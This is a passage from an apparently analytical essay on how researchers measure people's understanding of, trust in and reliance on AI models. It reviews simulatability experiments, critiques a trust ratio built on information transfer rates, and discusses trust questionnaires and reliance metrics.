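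$$\text{simulation error} = |m-u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m-u_a|$$

For example, the model predicts a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, which participants saw as $1.0 million. Someone who guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million has a simulation error of $200,000. If that person then estimates the price at $900,000, their deviation from the model's prediction is $100,000. A low deviation means that the person followed the model closely, but whether that was a good choice depends on whether the model is right.

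People who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error, as the experimenters had predicted. But they did not follow the model significantly more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature model, although the experimenters had predicted that they would. Following the model more closely would have been a good idea, since its estimates were better on average than the participants' estimates. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in deviation from the model's estimates, so a smaller difference could have gone undetected.

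The last two apartments were unusual. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000 for it, but $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw either model's coefficients corrected this implausible output less than people who saw no coefficients. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 although the two-feature formula gives $1.19 million. Here, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people's estimates deviated from the model's, but it made their price estimates less accurate. People with no model did best on this apartment, although they did worst on ordinary ones.

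The second experiment divided the prices by ten to match typical US prices, in case unfamiliarity with the New York market had explained the first results. The findings were nearly the same. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model and estimating ordinary prices, although the experimenters made these comparisons only after seeing the data.

The two-feature formula made a group better at predicting the model but not at using it. These comparisons are between group averages, so they can't show whether the people who predicted the model best within each group also made the best decisions.

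### Why visible coefficients hid a serious error

The third experiment changed the order. Participants estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they had heard of any model. They then went through the apartments again with the model's output and the reminder of their own first estimate, and gave a final one. This allowed the experimenters to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure in research on how people use advice:

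$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate and $u_2$ the final one. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees an output of $1.2 million and settles on $1.0 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. Unlike deviation, the weight of advice distinguishes a person who moved a long way towards the model's output from one who agreed with it from the start. However, it ignores the direction of the move, so going from $800,000 down to $600,000 would also score 0.5. It is undefined if the first estimate equals the output, so the experimenters left those cases out.

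The weight of advice was not significantly higher with the two-feature formula than with the hidden eight-feature model. Relabelling the hidden model as a "human expert" made no significant difference either. This time, people who saw coefficients were no worse at correcting the outputs for the unusual apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is information overload: a screen full of coefficients may distract people from noticing that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms, and estimating the price beforehand gives them a chance to notice. The other is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they can already see. In the first two experiments, people estimated each price with their guess at the model's output still on the screen. Those who could simulate the formula well had guessed close to $1.5 million for the invented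 apartment, while the others had guessed lower, more realistic prices.

If anchoring played a part, being good at predicting the model made people's decisions worse, at least when the experimenter asked for the prediction before the decision. Decisions could also get worse because people who have learned to think like the model are likely to share its mistakes. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's outputs before seeing them, probably because they had learned the value the formula gave a bathroom.

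The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, so people had no guess of their own to anchor on. It used only the two-feature model and included two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula still gives $1.14 million for the second, which had only 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take this into account.

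Again, people who saw the coefficients but not the message corrected both outputs less than people who saw neither, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. People who saw the message corrected the outputs more, and whether they also saw the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, but the evidence is indirect. The message drew attention to the layout but also told people to do something about it, and that instruction could have made both groups adjust their estimates for the same reason.

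The results come from laypeople, one kind of model and one task. People who saw the two-feature formula also knew six facts that the model ignored, and may have thought it too crude to rely on. The eight-feature formula had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which may have looked like a mistake. Experiments with other models could turn out differently, but these results show that making a model easier to predict doesn't reliably make people better at using it.

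### Predicting an AI's decision and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of test directly. It used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI judged 75% of the plates correctly.

One group of 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about plates of food. For half the plates, they saw four similar plates as an explanation, and for the other half they saw a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. A separate group of 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Some had no help, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with one kind of explanation for half the plates and the other kind for the rest.

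| Task | Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| | Preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Judge the food | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| | Preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test gave no reason to choose one explanation over the other. In the decision task, people caught the AI's mistakes significantly more often when shown similar plates, but they preferred the list of ingredients and trusted the AI more with it. People in the prediction test had preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

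They think mental effort explains the difference. People who have to predict an AI's outputs must study its explanations. People making a decision can skip the explanations and accept the recommendation, and are more likely to do so if the explanation takes effort to understand. Participants in the prediction test said that the list of ingredients required more thinking. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction test. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

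The evidence against prediction tests is weaker than it looks because the prediction test in this study was poor. Participants could see each plate's true fat content, so they could have matched the AI 75% of the time by ignoring the explanations and always giving the correct answer, but they matched it only 64% of the time. A test on which people score below that baseline is unlikely to detect a modest difference between explanations. The explanations also differed slightly between tasks, since those in the decision task revealed the AI's recommendation.

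Which explanation is better for decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the experiment's error rate of 25%, people would be right on about 74% of plates when shown similar plates and 73% when shown ingredients. If their behaviour stayed the same, they would make more correct decisions with ingredients once the AI was wrong less than about one time in six. This assumes that the 3-point advantage of ingredients when the AI was right is real, though it wasn't statistically significant. The larger advantage of similar plates when the AI was wrong matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

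### Recent studies of understanding and decisions in the same people

Buçinca and colleagues used different people for each task, so their results can't show whether a person who predicts well also decides well. Two more recent experiments measured understanding and decisions in the same people, but tested understanding in ways other than having them predict outputs.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to estimate hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model and graphs of how each factor affected its output. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it would make visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. After practising with feedback, participants were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. But they correctly answered only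 about 48% of questions about how the model worked, compared with 20% expected from guessing. When asked where the model was most wrong, they were right about 33% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

So people beat the model while knowing only a little about it. Kruschel and colleagues concede they can't tell how much of this success came from learning about the model and how much from common sense about the weather. A group that estimated rentals without the model would have helped separate the two. The apartment experiments found roughly the opposite: people with a simple formula knew the model well and gained nothing from it. In both cases, what people knew about the task seems to have mattered at least as much as what they knew about the model.

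He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Most also had access to explanations. Participants were right 64.5% of the time on average, although the AI was right 70% of the time. The experimenters measured understanding by comparing the three facts each person considered most important in their own decision with those that mattered most in the AI's. This measures whether people decide for the same reasons as the AI, so someone could score well without knowing anything about it, or understand it perfectly and score badly because they disagreed with it.

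Other recent work suggests that explanations may add little once people can see the output. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. The experimenters had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that held for the test questions, participants would have done much better by accepting every answer.

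*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, cites a 2019 experiment in which teams of people and AI performed better when the people had an accurate idea of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, although the AI itself was no more accurate. Knowing where a model tends to fail is more directly useful than knowing what it will output, because people then know when to overrule it. To find out how closely predicting a model is related to using it well, an experimenter could have the same people make decisions on some items and then predict outputs for others, so that the predictions can't anchor the decisions.

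### Which uses need which test

Some people's whole job is to replicate the model. Vaughan and Wallach mention scoring systems simple enough to memorise and apply without pencil and paper, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give the example of decision rules for field workers. In these cases, agreement and response time measure almost exactly what matters, and the test should contain the same mix of cases as the job.

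People also need to predict a model when they must act before seeing its output. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether paying off a debt would change the lender's decision. Counterfactual simulation suits this case if the altered inputs are changes the applicant could really make. Someone deciding whether to give a task to a language model mainly needs to predict whether the model will succeed, and often doesn't need to predict its answer.

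If people see the model's output when they decide, experimenters should test their decisions. They should compare people alone, the model alone, people with the model's output, and people with the output and an explanation. Without the result for the model alone, an explanation could seem to help even though people would do better by accepting every output. Experimenters should also separately report people's accuracy on cases the model gets wrong, as the food experiment shows.

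Measuring how well people find a model's faults requires another test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew that an extra bathroom would mislead their model because they could read its coefficient, and the pneumonia researchers found the rule about asthma by reading their model's rules. Visible formulas can help people who have time to look for faults, even if they distract someone estimating a price. An experimenter can test this by planting a fault in a model and counting how many people find it.

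Some uses of a model depend on people knowing the actual reasons for its outputs. Two American laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, require lenders to explain their credit decisions, and a policymaker may want assurance that a model for judicial decisions doesn't rely on race or a proxy for it. High agreement is poor evidence that people know these reasons, since a person can predict most outputs while being wrong about the reasons for them. It is better to ask people which facts the model used and what effect each one had, then check their answers against the model.

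## Deriving a trust score from replication

Schmidt and Biessmann also wanted to measure whether people trust a model too much. Agreement with the model isn't enough, because it ignores whether the model is right. Complete agreement could mean that someone is copying a poor model's mistakes or correctly accepting the outputs of a flawless one.

They wanted a score that is high when people go along with wrong outputs, and low when people reject them or take longer over them. Their trust ratio divides the information transfer rate (ITR) measured against the model's outputs by the ITR measured against the true labels:

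$$\bar T = \frac{\mathrm{ITR}_{\text{model outputs}}}{\mathrm{ITR}_{\text{true labels}}}$$

Schmidt and Biessmann interpret a value above one as overtrust, because people's answers are then closer to the model's outputs than to the truth. They take a value below one to mean that people rely more on their own judgement. They reported these ratios:

| Task | Random highlights | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
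| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Not tested | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |
| Books | 0.673 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.959 |

Only COVAR highlights on film reviews gave a ratio above one, and they concluded that these highlights made workers overtrust the classifier.

The ratio of 0.673 for random highlights is puzzling. Random words contain no information about the classifier, so the ratio should be close to the 0.946 without highlights. If the 4.5% drop in the ITR against the model's outputs is relative to the 0.156 bits per second in the main experiment, a ratio of 0.673 implies an ITR of 0.221 against the true labels, which is higher than with LIME or COVAR. I don't see why random highlights would help people find the right category, so the separate experiment with them probably differed in some other way. Schmidt and Biessmann give no uncertainty intervals for the ratios, and I would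 not draw conclusions from the differences between 0.946, 0.956 and 0.959.

### Response time cancels out

Schmidt and Biessmann write that the ratio captures "also how much time is spent for decision making", and they consider this crucial for measuring trust. But both ITRs come from the same trials, so they have the same average response time $\bar t$. With $H$ for people's answers, $M$ for the model's outputs and $L$ for the true labels,

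$$\bar T = \frac{I(H;M)/\bar t}{I(H;L)/\bar t} = \frac{I(H;M)}{I(H;L)}$$

A worker who takes twice as long to give the same answers halves both rates, so the ratio stays the same. Slowing down only on the model's mistakes doesn't change the ratio either, because both rates use the worker's average time across all items. For example, someone who spends 30 seconds on each review the classifier gets wrong and 5 seconds on each of the others has an average of 8.25 seconds in both rates. To detect this kind of caution, experimenters can compare the average time on items the model gets right with the average time on items it gets wrong.

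### Reference values for the ratio

The reference values below show what ratio to expect from people who behave in known ways. They follow from Schmidt and Biessmann's definition but don't appear in their paper. They are for a task with two equally common classes, mistakes that are equally likely in both, and a model that is right 87% of the time. The ratio is then $f(\text{agreement})/f(\text{accuracy})$, where $f(a) = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ is the earlier conversion from the share of matching answers to bits.

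| Person | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Trust ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives the true label | 100% | 87% | 0.44 |
| Is right 78% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the model's | 78% | 71% | 0.53 |
| Always copies the model | 87% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Always gives the opposite of the model's output | 13% | 0% | 2.26 |

The last person distrusts the model completely but gets the same score as the copier, because mutual information is as high when answers are always opposite as when they always match. The ratio is therefore meaningful only for people who do better than chance.

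Without highlights, the film-review workers were right 78% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they should have scored about 0.53, but they scored 0.713. Using their separate accuracies for the two classes (87% and 69%) still gives 0.53. The classifier may have done better on these 1,024 reviews than on the full test set, but it would need to be right on about 93% of them to explain the gap. More likely, the workers and the classifier tended to get the same reviews wrong, even though the workers had no information about the classifier.

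The reference values also depend heavily on the model's accuracy. They range from 0.12 for a perfect labeller to 8.4 for a copier when the model is right 70% of the time, but only from 0.92 to 1.09 when it is right 99% of the time. A ratio of 1.05 would be a sign of heavy copying for the second model but not the first, so comparing ratios between tasks or models can be misleading.

For a nearly perfect model, the two ITRs are almost the same, because predicting the model's output is almost the same task as finding the right answer. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared highlighted words with highlighted sentences using nearly perfect text classifiers, and calculated the ITR against the true labels partly for this reason.

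### When the ratio exceeds one

Under the same assumptions about classes and mistakes, the ratio exceeds one exactly when people repeat more than half of the model's mistakes. This result isn't in Schmidt and Biessmann's paper either, but the proof is short.

Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $r$ the share of its right outputs that a person matches, and $s$ the share of its mistakes that the person repeats. With two classes, anyone who doesn't repeat a mistake must give the true label. The person's accuracy $q$ and agreement $A$ are therefore

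$$q = pr + (1-p)(1-s), \qquad A = pr + (1-p)s$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$A - q = (1-p)(2s-1)$$

Suppose the person beats chance on both measures, so $A$ and $q$ are above 0.5. In that range $f$ rises with $a$, so $f(A)/f(q) > 1$ exactly when $A > q$. If the model makes any mistakes, $A > q$ exactly when $s > 0.5$.

How often people match the model's right outputs doesn't affect whether the ratio is above or below one, because $r$ cancels out of the difference. This undermines interpreting a ratio of one as calibrated trust, which means trusting a model where it deserves trust and distrusting it where it doesn't. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, interprets the ratio this way and takes values below one to indicate too much unwarranted distrust.

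But someone who matches every right output and tosses a coin whenever the model is wrong scores exactly one, despite repeating half of the model's mistakes. Someone who matches only 70% of the right outputs and tosses a coin whenever the model is wrong gets the same score. Someone whose trust was perfectly calibrated would match every right output and repeat no mistakes, but would score 0.44, which on Miller's reading means too much distrust.

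A ratio above one doesn't mean that following the model has made people less accurate. A worker who copied every output on film reviews would have a ratio of 2.26 and still be right more often than the workers who saw COVAR highlights.

With nine categories, a person can avoid the model's mistake and still choose a wrong category. Agreement with the model exceeds accuracy when people repeat the model's mistakes more often than they correct them. This is only a rough guide to the ratio for books, because some categories are much easier to confuse than others.

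### Agreement is not reliance

Miller's main objection is that the ratio measures agreement, whereas people show trust by choosing to rely on something. The film-review workers didn't know about the classifier, so they couldn't choose to rely on it.

He suggests keeping the part of the design he finds useful: the experimenter knows which of the model's outputs are right and can choose the test items accordingly. After participants have had some experience with the model and its explanations, the experimenter shows them a new item without the model's output or explanation. The participants then choose whether to let the model answer or to answer themselves.

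Because people can't see the output, they have to judge whether the model is likely to get this sort of item right, rather than whether they like its answer. For example, someone who has noticed that the classifier misreads sarcasm could hand over plain reviews and keep the sarcastic ones. The experimenter can then compare how often people hand over items the model gets right with how often they hand over items it gets wrong. The result would still depend on people's confidence in their own ability, so it would be useful to know how accurate they are without the model.

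Miller's modification makes the test a different experiment, and it can't correct a ratio calculated from answers people gave without that choice. Like the original test, it also requires true labels, which Miller notes may be unavailable or unreliable.

A related definition makes it clear why agreement is a poor substitute. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance on an AI as the probability of choosing its recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

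$$\gamma = \Pr\left[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the AI's recommendation and $y^H$ the person's own. If the two recommendations are the same, we can't tell from the final decision which one the person followed. Most of the agreement in the film-review experiment is probably of this kind, because a favourable review usually looks favourable to both the worker and the classifier. Schmidt and Biessmann didn't record what each worker would have answered without highlights, so nobody can calculate $\gamma$ for individual workers from their data.

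### Shared mistakes without any influence

People can also repeat a model's mistakes because the same items are hard for both. Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set out a result by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that programs written independently will still tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. In a later version of the result, the programs come from different methods, which is closer to comparing a person with a model. If $e_H$ and $e_M$ are the chances that the person and the model get a given item wrong, then over all items

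$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = \mathbb{E}[e_H]\,\mathbb{E}[e_M] + \mathrm{Cov}(e_H, e_M)$$

The covariance is positive if items that are hard for people also tend to be hard for the model. People and the model will then share more mistakes than expected by chance, even if neither influences the other.

This alone can push the trust ratio above one. Suppose that one film review in ten reads like the opposite of its star rating, such as a warm review with only three stars. The model gets 94% of these reviews wrong and 4% of the others, so it is right 87% of the time overall. People who know nothing about the model get 80% of the odd reviews wrong and 15% of the others. They repeat 62% of the model's mistakes and have a trust ratio of 1.25, slightly higher than the 1.215 that Schmidt and Biessmann interpreted as overtrust. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a ratio above one doesn't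 establish that a model has influenced anyone.

Real data suggest that shared mistakes are common. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin lesions and judgements of online reviews. They took cases where an AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it, then checked what a second person chose. Neither person had seen the AI's answer. The second person made the same mistake as the AI in 53% of these cases. The figure for all of the AI's mistakes may be higher, since these cases include only mistakes that at least one person had avoided. Some of the overlap may come from the scoring, because a few datasets counted an answer of "unsure" as wrong.

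How much people and models have in common varies with the model. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this by error consistency. They compare the share of items that two observers both get right or both get wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the share expected if their mistakes were independent, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

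A value of zero means no more overlap than chance. In two of the three experiments with altered images, the consistency between people and image-recognition networks was close to zero, although people were fairly consistent with each other. More recent models can be much closer to people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, reports the correlation between whether a model is right about an image and how many people are right about it. The correlation was 0.53 for the image model SigLIP and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. With models like Claude Opus 4.6, a high trust ratio would be even weaker evidence of influence.

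A control group largely solves this problem. Shared difficulty can explain why the ratio was 0.713 rather than 0.53 without highlights, but it can't easily explain why the ratio rose to 1.215 with COVAR, because workers labelled the same reviews in every condition. The highlights probably caused the rise, but that isn't evidence that people trusted the classifier.

### Reporting right and wrong outputs separately

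The ratio can still be useful for comparing conditions that use the same model and items. If it rises when people see an explanation, their answers have become more informative about the model's outputs relative to how informative they are about the truth. Anyone can also calculate it from two published ITRs, without the individual answers.

But a change in the ratio doesn't show which behavior changed. Suppose workers repeat 34% of the classifier's mistakes throughout, but go from matching 80% of its right outputs to 95%. The ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.78, although they are just as likely to follow the classifier when it is wrong. It is clearer to report separately how often people match right outputs and how often they repeat wrong ones.

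Schmidt and Biessmann didn't publish these two figures for film reviews, but they can be estimated from the study's ITRs and response times. The estimates below are approximate because they again assume a model that is right 87% of the time and mistakes that are equally likely in both classes.

| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported trust ratio | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |
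| Matched the classifier when it was right | 80% | 87% | 92% |
| Repeated the classifier's mistake when it was wrong | 34% | 48% | 61% |
| Error consistency ($\kappa$) | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The ratio combines a benefit and a drawback that the two middle rows show separately. For every 100 reviews, COVAR highlights led to about ten more correct answers where the classifier was right and about four fewer where it was wrong. A company buying labels would probably accept that trade, but a hospital that employs doctors to catch a model's mistakes might not if the model's explanations had a similar effect.

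When people answer only once, Berger and colleagues estimate influence from such figures by dividing the change between the control group and the group with advice by the largest possible change. Applied to the estimates for COVAR, this suggests that about 61% of the workers who would otherwise have disagreed with a right output agreed with it because of the highlights, as did about 41% of those who would otherwise have disagreed with a wrong one. The calculation assumes that the highlights didn't cause anyone who would otherwise have agreed with the classifier to disagree. Berger and colleagues calculate this separately for each case, which is more accurate than using totals.

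In a follow-up experiment, *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, Schmidt and Biessmann separated right and wrong outputs themselves. They asked 248 Mechanical Turk workers to label 50 film reviews, of which the classifier got 80% right. This time one group saw the classifier's output as well as COVAR highlights, and another also saw its confidence. Both groups agreed with the classifier more than a control group did, but were not significantly more accurate. Workers who saw the classifier's output repeated significantly more of its mistakes, but seeing the output made no significant difference when the classifier was right.

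They also divided the reviews by how certain the classifier was. Seeing its output made workers more accurate where it was certain and less accurate where it was uncertain. A single trust ratio for all 50 reviews would not have shown this difference. A company that doesn't know the true labels can still use the finding, for example by hiding the output when the classifier is uncertain.

Reliance researchers already report separate figures fairly often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 measured how often people accepted wrong advice and 8 measured how often they rejected right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why both are necessary. People followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time with one interface, compared with 77.4% and 35.4% with another. The study concludes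 that people had become more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was right. If the task had two balanced classes and evenly spread mistakes, the trust ratio would have risen from 1.6 to 2.1. That looks like a large increase in overtrust, even though people's decisions had become more accurate overall.

The main practical difficulty is getting enough of the model's mistakes to analyse. In the follow-up experiment, the classifier was wrong on only ten reviews. Testing hundreds of workers can show precisely how people respond to those ten, but one or two unusual reviews could still change the result. Measuring how people respond to a model's mistakes in general requires many different mistakes.

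## Measuring trust by questionnaire and by reliance

The trust ratio estimates trust from people's answers, even when they don't know a model exists. Researchers more often ask people how much they trust a model, or watch whether they rely on it. These two methods can give opposite results, because people can rely on a model without trusting it, or the reverse.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Miller starts from a definition of trust in organisations that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995. Under this definition, you trust someone when you are willing to be vulnerable to their actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. A loan officer who relies on a model's credit scores is vulnerable because a wrong score may lead the bank to lend to someone who never repays.

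Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) add in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people trust a model to do something in particular, called a contract, such as classifying correctly or keeping data private. Someone can trust a model with one contract and not another. They trust it if they believe it will fulfil the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does, so trust requires them to see some risk. Distrust involves a belief that the model may fail, which makes it more than a lack of trust.

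Trustworthiness is a property of the model, namely that it is capable of fulfilling the contract. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would lower the trust. This gives four cases:

| | The model is trustworthy | The model is not trustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person trusts it | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| The person distrusts it | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

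The table is slightly too simple, because trust in a good model can also be unwarranted. Someone may trust an accurate model only because it has a polished interface. They will generally get accurate outputs, but they would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much.

A model's overall accuracy doesn't by itself determine how far someone should trust it. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is no more accurate overall than a coin toss but does much better on some kinds of case than on others. Someone who knows which kinds it does better on has good reason to trust it in those cases.

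On this account, trusting a model is different from being able to predict its outputs, and a person can do either without the other. Jacovi and colleagues accept simulatability as a rough sign of whether trust has achieved its purpose, which they take to be anticipating what the model will do. But they point out that using it this way assumes the trust already exists.

They also argue that many tasks are too easy or too inconsequential for the question of trust to arise. Of seven language datasets common in research on explanations, they think only two or three involve both enough risk and enough effort, which they define as at least a few minutes of reading. The workers in Schmidt and Biessmann's 2019 experiment averaged less than nine seconds per film review, and they seem to have had little to lose if the classifier was wrong.

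### Asking people how much they trust a model

Most studies of trust in AI use questionnaires, and the most popular is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable".

The wording draws heavily on trust between people. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) prints the statements with related words to clarify them, and the words for "reliable" include "friendship" and "love". Another of the 12 statements is about integrity, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to have integrity. It also argues that the first four statements all measure much the same thing, and that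 the experimenter already knows how familiar participants are with the system, which is the subject of another statement.

In that paper, Hoffman and colleagues recommend a shorter scale for systems that explain themselves. People rate eight statements from 1 to 5. They say whether they:

- are confident in the tool and feel that it works well
- find its outputs very predictable
- can count on it to be correct all the time
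- feel safe relying on it for the right answers
- find that it works very quickly
- are wary of it
- think it does the task better than a novice
- like using it to make decisions

Most of the statements come from a questionnaire about learning to use cruise control. Hoffman and colleagues infer that the new scale is valid because it overlaps with older ones, but this overlap is weak evidence if the older scales have faults.

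People may strongly agree with the statement about predictability and still fail to predict the model's outputs, so asking them is not the same as testing them. Someone with an accurate view of a model that is right 80% of the time should disagree that it is "correct all the time", so the highest score on this scale isn't the best one. An experimenter can't tell from any questionnaire whether trust is warranted without also knowing how good the model is.

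Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people about their trust only after they have used the system for a while, then asking again as they continue to use it, because trust can collapse after one conspicuous error. A single rating at the end would not show such a drop.

### Whether trust and distrust belong on one scale

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, which would let researchers reverse the ratings of the five distrust statements, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all 12. But someone who answers 6 to every statement then scores 4.3, and someone who answers 4 to every statement scores 4.0. The average barely distinguishes a person with strong, conflicting attitudes from one with hardly any. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) also objects to this way of scoring, and cites a 2008 analysis by Spain and colleagues that found two separate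 factors.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the scale on 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, and rated the AI after each. Each person saw one AI work well and the other fail. The failing chatbot stated that the sky is brown, and the failing car didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

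A one-factor model fitted the ratings poorly, and a two-factor model fitted them better. RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06, fell from 0.157 with one factor to 0.103 with two, which is still too high. Another fit index, which should be at least 0.95, rose from 0.887 to 0.952.

The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70. If they measured exact opposites, it would be −1, apart from the effect of noise in the ratings. The usual correction for noise divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

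$$\frac{-0.70}{\sqrt{0.94 \times 0.88}} = -0.77$$

So noise doesn't explain the gap. The two scores also correlated differently with positive feelings, at 0.41 for trust and only −0.17 for distrust.

The case for two factors isn't conclusive. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, so the split may partly reflect how people respond to wording. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which used a German trust scale, reports a correlation of −0.6 between trust and distrust, but with reliabilities of only 0.73 and 0.68. The same correction for unreliability gives −0.85, which is much closer to the −1 expected from a single dimension. Reporting two scores is still safer, because anyone can combine them later.

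Scharowski and colleagues also found that the scale distinguished good AI from bad. The difference between the two kinds of video accounted for about 45% of the variation in trust ratings. But the bad AI's failures were blatant, so this doesn't show that the scale could distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. The participants also didn't depend on the AI for anything. They rated the video of the good chatbot 8 out of 100 for risk, so the situation hardly called for trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it.

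According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about generative AI, McGrath and colleagues validated the 12 statements for current AI applications in 2025 and derived a three-statement form. Ratings on both versions changed when the experimenters changed how trustworthy the system was. The short form also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system, though that intention is itself self-reported. Three statements are quick enough to repeat throughout an experiment, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend.

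### Following an output that people can see

The simplest behavioural measure is how often people's final answers match a model output they have seen. This also counts every case where they would have given the same answer without seeing the output. Most researchers now ask for an answer first, then show the output and let people revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

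Ten of those experiments used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where a person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and relative self-reliance covers those where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the right answer}}{\text{person wrong at first, AI right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{keeps the right answer}}{\text{person right at first, AI wrong}}$$

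Suppose an AI labels 100 film reviews and gets 80 right. A person starts out wrong on 20 of those 80 and switches to the AI's answer on 15, which gives a RAIR of 0.75. Of the 20 reviews the AI gets wrong, the person starts out right on 12 and keeps the right answer on 6, which gives an RSR of 0.5. The person's final answers match 14 of the AI's 20 mistakes. A researcher who looked only at final answers would report 70% over-reliance, but the person had already made 8 of those 14 mistakes before seeing the AI's answer.

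Asking people for an answer before they see the model's output makes them do the whole task themselves, when part of the appeal of a model may be that they don't have to. People may also be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. The results may therefore not apply where people see the output from the start.

In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explanations usually didn't help people tell right advice from wrong. Interfaces that made people think before accepting advice helped, and so did second opinions. But 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople, and seven used a simulated AI, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to experts working with real systems.

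### When transparency lowers trust

In *Transparency and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (*Journal of Decision Systems*, 2020), Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner varied the information they gave to people using a text classifier and found that telling people more about a model can reduce their trust in it. Whether this is harmful depends on which predictions people stop following.

Suppose that a model labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 80% of the time. People who see its predictions follow 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With only two classes, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so they are right

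$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%$$

of the time, which is better than the model alone.

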